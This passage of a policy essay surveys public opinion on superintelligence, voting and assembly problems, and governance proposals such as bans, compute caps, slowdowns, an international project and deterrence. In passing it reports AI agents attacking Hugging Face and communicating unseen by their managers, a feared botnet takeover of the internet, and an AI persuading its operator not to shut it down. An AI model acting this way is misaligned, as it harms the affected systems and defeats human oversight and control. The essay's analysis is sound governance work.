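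Even so, 58% of respondents thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. People can also oppose superintelligence without opposing AI in general. In the same month, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults about AI in general and found mixed opinions about its risks and benefits.

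Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered US voters in September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The question was about companies, so some of those opposed might accept a government or international project. A YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in Britain found that 60% favoured a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI (Slashdot, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*).

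Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters recruited from opt-in panels. When asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, 82% agreed. But when voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. The ban would cover more systems, which may explain part of the difference, but the first question also offered no alternative. Support for a ban on local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with AI safety rules instead of one without them.

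Polls about speed have similar results. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

None of these polls asked people which future they hope for, though some answers rule out certain scenarios. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That rules out a gatekeeper, because anyone who wanted to build a rival superintelligence would switch it off first. It also rules out a benevolent dictator, which wouldn't have ultimate control if people could switch it off. But few respondents can have had these scenarios in mind, and an off switch is compatible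 with the worst kind of enslaved god, in which a tyrant holds the switch.

### Other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which was better. Each regulation put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. They used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to people.

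People chose regulations that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. This preference was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance. On average, people also preferred government authority to company authority and international rules to national ones, but each of these effects was about a quarter as large. Support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

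The experiment was about regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, so it doesn't show which long-term future people want. Someone who wants strict safety rules in those areas might hope for a superintelligent AI controlled by humans (an "enslaved god"), an egalitarian utopia or a world much like today's.

Hopes for AI vary more between countries than support for safety does. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, respondents in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, while those in Nigeria were the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). In a nine-country survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or answered "don't know",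 according to Social Europe. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so polls of them are a weak guide to how a worldwide vote would go.

### Three groups and no winner

Even complete knowledge of what everyone wants might not produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups rank three of the scenarios.

| What the group cares about most | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
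| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-government | Gatekeeper | Egalitarian utopia | Benevolent dictator |
| Equality | Egalitarian utopia | Benevolent dictator | Gatekeeper |
| Health and safety | Benevolent dictator | Gatekeeper | Egalitarian utopia |

All three rankings are reasonable. The self-government group likes the gatekeeper because it stops any other AI from taking over. The equality group puts the gatekeeper last because it holds back technology and shares out nothing. The health and safety group puts the egalitarian utopia last because nothing there would stop someone from building a hostile superintelligence.

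Now let them vote on two scenarios at a time:

- Gatekeeper beats egalitarian utopia by two to one, with the votes of the self-government and health groups.
- Egalitarian utopia beats benevolent dictator by two to one, with the votes of the self-government and equality groups.
- Benevolent dictator beats gatekeeper by two to one, with the votes of the equality and health groups.

Whichever scenario the world chose, two-thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give great power to whoever sets the order of voting. In this example, the scenario that enters the voting last always wins. If the first vote is between gatekeeper and egalitarian utopia, gatekeeper wins and then loses to benevolent dictator.

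A better voting method can't fully solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a method of combining people's rankings can meet three reasonable conditions only if it always follows one particular person's ranking. The method must always produce a consistent ranking, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and compare any two options using only how people rank those two.

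A cycle does less harm when people can change their decision, because each group eventually gets its turn. But some of these scenarios would end the voting. Suppose the world starts as an egalitarian utopia, and two-thirds of people prefer a gatekeeper, so they build one. Two-thirds would then prefer a benevolent dictator, but the gatekeeper would stop anyone from building one.

Real majority preferences may not form a cycle, in which every option loses to some other option. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, mandatory standards beat a ban by 66% to 21% and no regulation by 78% to 8%, while a ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. These three options lie on a line from lenient to strict. If everyone prefers whatever is closest to their own position on such a line, there can't be a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats everything else. Tegmark's scenarios, however, differ in freedom,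 wealth and safety, so people may not agree on how to arrange them along a single line.

### Deciding something that nobody can undo

Majority voting works well for ordinary laws because the losers can win a later vote, but a vote to build a benevolent dictator might be the last one. A country could require a larger majority, say three-quarters, for any step it can't reverse. None of the three scenarios would then have enough support to replace another, so things would stay as they were, which would suit Ben better than Ana. The rule also wouldn't protect anyone if another country took such a step.

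Voting also leaves out most of the people who would live with the result. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, a choice that lasted a thousand years would affect 130 billion people who don't exist yet. The 8 billion people alive now would be about 6% of everyone affected.

Bargaining can do better than voting when people care about different things. One group might want to keep superintelligence away from Earth, while another wants to fill distant galaxies with digital minds. A vote would disappoint one of them, but a deal could give each nearly everything it wants.

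However, the terms of a deal depend on what each side could get without one. Suppose a company and the public are dividing benefits worth 100, and they split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. If neither would get anything without a deal, each gets 50. If the company could go ahead alone and keep 60 while the public got nothing, agreeing adds only 40, so the company ends up with 80 and the public with 20. The public may not get its 20 unless it secures its share, or a veto it can enforce, before the company has a superintelligence.

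A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. Ireland convened one with 99 citizens, who recommended changing the country's abortion law. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Assemblies seem well suited to questions about AI, because many people are undecided and poll answers depend heavily on the wording.

A small, randomly chosen assembly can differ from the public by chance. If 55% of the public opposes a plan, there is about a 16% chance that most members of a 99-person assembly will support it, even before they hear any evidence. That risk may be acceptable for a law that parliament can repeal. For a superintelligence, a government could require three separate assemblies to approve, which would reduce the chance of approving a plan that most of the public opposes to about 0.4%. But if 55% of the public supported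 the plan, all three assemblies would approve it only about 60% of the time. Extra assemblies wouldn't help if they all heard from the same mistaken experts.

In *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark suggests building many kinds of society and letting people choose which one to live in. This could avoid some collective choices, since one society could have strict moral rules and another relaxed ones. People who regretted their choice could move.

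This wouldn't settle the dispute between the three groups. A gatekeeper has to stop people everywhere from building a rival, including people who never wanted a gatekeeper. An egalitarian community couldn't defend itself against any superintelligence in a neighboring community. Someone must also set the rules that all communities share, such as whether people may leave, how parents may treat their children and which weapons are illegal. In the benevolent dictator scenario, the AI sets these rules.

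### Who decides now?

None of these procedures governs the development of superintelligence. OpenAI says AGI has to be democratically governed, yet it and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to pause training in 2026 and for how long. In the October 2025 poll, technology companies came fourth among the bodies Americans wanted to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. In the British poll, only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation. Even so, 67% of the Americans polled expected someone to develop superhuman AI.

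When several companies can each build an AI system without the others' agreement, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose the system would be a disaster, and each of five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one company builds it (1 − 0.9⁵).

Customers can stop using a chatbot they don't want, but they can't opt out of a superintelligence that affects them whether or not they pay for it. This is a problem for a defense that the companies' supporters could offer, which is that nobody voted on the printing press or the internet either, and that people decide about new technology by buying it or not.

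Elected governments could overrule the companies, but voters give them little reason to. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A politician can therefore ignore what most people want on AI and lose few votes. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and in the AP-NORC poll 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to AI matches public preferences less well than the European Union's or China's, even among Americans.

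Giving the decision to governments wouldn't satisfy everyone either. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*.

Almost four-fifths of people live outside the United States and China and can't vote for or pressure either government. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in 11 of the 15 countries Public First surveyed, a clear majority believed China was ahead of the United States in AI, but thinking a country was ahead didn't mean trusting it. Nigerians who hope AI will make them richer and Canadians who fear what it will do to society have almost no say in whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

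## What could steer AI development, and towards what?

Most of the world has little say over superintelligence. The governments and companies that do have a say could ban it, limit the chips it needs, slow its development, change who builds it, threaten anyone who gets too far ahead, or improve the world's defences first.

### A ban with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. They would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents AI tools that help people flourish as the alternative. At one point the institute counted 71,390 signatories.

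The conditions put the burden of proof on developers, as drug laws do on pharmaceutical companies. But a drug company can try a new medicine on a few volunteers before seeking approval, while AI developers could not test a superintelligence that they were banned from building. Scientists would have to reach consensus from experiments on weaker systems. AI researchers surveyed in 2024 disagreed widely about the danger, so a ban meant to be temporary could last indefinitely.

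Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Someone who would welcome a safe superintelligence could sign the 2025 statement but would have to oppose this bill.

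Either ban makes Tegmark's futures without superintelligence more likely. The best of these is something like his egalitarian utopia, but enforcement could lead to his 1984 scenario if it grows into worldwide surveillance. A ban fails if one country or one hidden project ignores it.

### Limits on computing power

To enforce a ban, inspectors need to tell illegal projects from legal ones. They can't measure how capable a model will be before its developer trains it, but they can measure how much computing power the training uses. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, bases his plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) on this measurement. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and he would close the "gates" to such systems until developers can guarantee that they are secure.

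Aguirre's website, Keep The Future Human, proposes standardized tracking of computing power, hard caps on it enforced by both law and hardware, and strict liability for the developers of highly autonomous and general systems. Chips are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy almost for free and send abroad. The caps would have to be international, because a developer could avoid a local one by moving. Aguirre's precedents include government limits on nuclear technology and human genetic engineering. The nuclear precedent is mixed, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

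A fixed cap would also get weaker as methods improved. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a system that needs nine times the cap today could be built legally in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more ordinary uses.

Strict liability means that a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Amodei prefers liability based on fault, under which companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and he thinks obeying AI laws shouldn't protect them from being sued. Strict liability gives a developer more reason to avoid a dangerous design altogether, but only up to the amount it can pay. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, and nobody could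 enforce liability if everyone died.

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that lack at least one of the three dangerous properties. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, can be far better at it than any biologist and do nothing else. For more general systems, he hopes developers will be able to prove mathematically that a person can shut them down. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that such proofs now work only for short programs and simple properties, and counts on AI to extend them. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a computer checked line by line, makes that more plausible. But someone would still have to define mathematically what it means to be able to shut down a system that might persuade its operator not to.

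If the plan worked, people would stay in charge and still get some of the medicine and wealth that Amodei hopes for. How much they would get is uncertain, because nobody knows which discoveries require a general system. The difference between a tool and an agent is also small. A general model that only answers questions becomes more autonomous as soon as someone writes a program that feeds it tasks and acts on its answers.

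### Slowing down without stopping

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They wanted the effort to be international, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

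Tools that let AI companies check whether their rivals are slowing down could help them out of the dilemma in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), because each company could then slow down without fear of falling behind.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wanted to move quickly because he thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet,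 a network of hijacked computers.

The third step is in tension with another part of his plan, which is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions would preserve the American lead and so give American companies room to slow down, but they would also give China a reason to distrust the offer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance.

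Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turns part of the plan into an outline for a law. Common Dreams summarises its five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
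- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Regulators could extend the waiting period, according to the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days.

The wait would matter most if AI became extremely fast at research. Even if a model could design its successor in a day, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But the wait wouldn't limit how much each generation improved on the last, and developers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI therefore objects that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

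Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make the deeper objection that nobody knows how to tell reliably what dangers a model might pose. If so, a government that approves models one at a time would be giving companies permission to continue dangerous work. The 2025 statement has the same problem, because scientists could reach a mistaken consensus using the same unreliable tests. A ban at least leaves less room for error while it lasts.

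Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, supports the five principles but doubts that they would constrain companies, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also says the evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

A successful slowdown would improve the odds of aligned superintelligence without changing who controls it. Amodei still wants the cures and the abundance, only later. OpenAI, in its statement of the same day, went a little further towards a different goal. It wants people to keep control of the future, so it would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would rule out even a perfectly kind version of Tegmark's benevolent dictator.

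### What does waiting cost?

Delaying superintelligence also leads to deaths, which is why Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. It makes sense to wait for a better surgeon, but the patient may die during the wait.

His timing model turns this into a calculation. People face a constant yearly risk of death before superintelligence and a much lower one afterwards. The chance that launching it kills everyone falls as safety research continues. Using his figures of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, a launch in *T* years gives the average person this many more years:

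40 × (1 − e^(−*T*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*T*/40) × (1 − risk at launch)

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the time they live afterwards, multiplied by their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

If the risk is 20% today and halves every year, launching immediately gives an average of 1,120 years. The best choice is to wait about two years and seven months, until the risk is 3.4%, which gives about 1,271 years. After that, deaths during the wait cost more than the extra safety is worth. The best delay depends on how fast the risk falls:

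| Yearly fall in a 20% risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of its current level | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1 year 3 months | 1.0% |

Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very fast. The second row is disturbing because a planner who cared only about the life expectancy of people alive today would accept almost a one-in-five chance of killing them all. Safety in that case improves too slowly to justify the deaths that would occur during a delay.

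The best delays are longer if superintelligence does less for health. If it added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the best delay in the third row would be about four years. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the best delay would be about three and a half years. Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, since the extra centuries then count for less. But if life after superintelligence were much better as well as longer, caring less about the distant future could favour a shorter delay.

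Bostrom emphasises that the model leaves out other important considerations. Anyone who also counts later generations will want to wait much longer whenever safety research is making progress.

For many of the values Bostrom tried, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Amodei's slowdown, this plan saves the extra time for when it is most useful, which is also when rivals are most tempted to overtake. Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good, so his paper is a stronger argument against long delays than against preparing for a short one.

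### One project for several countries

A pause would be easier if there were only one developer. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential for making chips. The members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to do the work.

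The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore decide most matters alone, which MacAskill thinks is necessary to get it to join. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

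The second requirement is the main check on the United States. Votes are proportional to ownership, except that companies get none. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52%, it could then meet the first requirement alone, but it would still need at least five of the other eight founders to meet the second.

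Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that decrypting it would require two-thirds of them. These safeguards would make it harder for an American president to seize the AI. The encryption would be weakest while the model was running, because the model would have to be decrypted somewhere.

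MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. That would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept this for a lead big enough to let the project pause and resume development. If the lead never appears, the plan fails and leaves a faster race with an extra competitor. The plan could also fail because of bureaucracy, or succeed so well that it concentrates power in the project's managers.

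The founding countries have only about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill admits that this is unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give more than one country control. He argues that a United Nations project would be more legitimate, but harder to achieve and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. He holds these views tentatively and published them as unfinished work. If the project succeeded, it would resemble Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario with a committee of democracies in charge, at least until the members negotiated a permanent arrangement, which MacAskill's draft treaty requires within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier.

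### Would rivals let anyone win?

China isn't a founding member in MacAskill's plan and might try to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed about to dominate through AI. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. If every major power expects this, none will try to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make it more stable through clear warnings and better ways to verify what rivals are doing. They also want to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

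The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look like one that will produce a better chatbot. OpenAI's own managers failed for weeks to understand signs that its agents were communicating, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. A state might therefore attack over a false alarm or miss the real event. Sabotage also destroys equipment but not knowledge, so a determined country could rebuild.

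When deterrence works, the result is something like RAND's Cold War 2, in which several powers advance at roughly the same speed. That makes a worldwide dictatorship less likely but does little to prevent misalignment, because two countries can each build a misaligned AI without either getting ahead. If deterrence fails, the result could be RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing. MacAskill's offer to outsiders can be seen as a way to avoid that. Countries that gave up frontier training would get a share of the project, cheap access to its AI and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would then have less to gain from attacking the project.

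### Building the shield first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid both a single AI project and threats between governments. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is much harder to hack. He calls this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. He also uses the "d" to mean decentralised, because he fears that any authority strong enough to control AI for everyone's benefit could become a tyranny.

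Better defences are useful in almost every scenario. Clean air and fast vaccines, for example, also make a city safer from natural diseases. People can build these defences without first agreeing on what future they want, and a rival can't remove the benefits by refusing to take part. But the approach assumes that researchers can tell defensive technology from offensive technology, which is difficult in the case of AI. The skill that OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face later helped OpenAI find and fix flaws in its own systems.

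Defence also has to keep up with every kind of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Air filters don't protect against an AI that persuades people to hand over power, or against owners who no longer need workers. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin added two measures in case defence wasn't enough. He would start with liability. If that failed, he would accept some central control, despite his strong support for decentralisation. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from international bodies to keep running, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

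### What governments have done

Governments have mostly chosen disclosure and voluntary promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents and for encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could stop a false alarm from leading to an attack, so it is useful even to countries that intend to keep racing. But it doesn't commit either side to slow down. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

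California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Neither law limits how capable a model may become. Publishing a plan may also change less than it seems to, since Anthropic, as thezvi points out, wrote one safety framework for SB 53 but works from another.

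Federal AI legislation has stalled, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democratic leaders have called for an AI law. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, so any strong bill would need many Republican votes.

A federal AI law would also need companies not to fight it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes Amodei's November essay but says Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says a federal law should be a minimum that states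 can exceed, and promises to make passing one a top priority. The next Congress can test that promise by writing the bill he describes.

### Different futures or different forecasts?

Some of these disputes would disappear if everyone agreed about the risks. Amodei thinks companies can make AI safe while they continue building it, but many signatories of the 2025 statement don't. If evidence settled that question, most of them could support the same policy. Other disputes would remain, because the people involved want different things or care about different people.

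They agree on more than their slogans suggest. Amodei's principles, the White House accord and MacAskill's treaty all include testing by outsiders. Amodei, MacAskill and Hendrycks all want stronger protection against theft. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common ways to measure AI and report incidents, which would also help to enforce a ban. They agree most widely on the need to be able to stop. Aguirre would cap computing power, MacAskill would use kill switches, and Buterin would use chips that need permission to run. The employees who signed the July letter asked for research on the tools for stopping. These groups could build such tools without agreeing on when to use them.

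| Proposals or step | What is at issue | Conflict or agreement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders and Casar's permanent ban, and the 2025 statement's conditional ban | Whether to allow a superintelligence that is safe and popular | Conflict only because they want different futures |
| An early launch on Bostrom's model, and a ban lasting generations | Whether people alive today should give up the benefits for later generations | Conflict mainly over whose future counts |
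| MacAskill's single project, and Buterin's decentralised development | Whether one shared authority is safer than many developers | Conflict partly over the future they want, partly over the risks |
| Amodei's slowdown, and the 2025 statement | Whether companies can make AI safe while still building it | Conflict mostly over the risks |
| MacAskill's project, and deterrence between states | Whether rivals would tolerate a leader | Conflict mostly over how states would behave |
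| Independent testing | Who does it, and whether a bad result blocks the model | Nearly all agree on the step |
| Protection against theft | How much delay and cost to accept | Nearly all agree on the step |
| Shared measurements and incident reports | How much companies and countries must reveal | Nearly all agree on the step |
| The ability to slow down or stop | When to use it, and who decides | Nearly all agree on the step |
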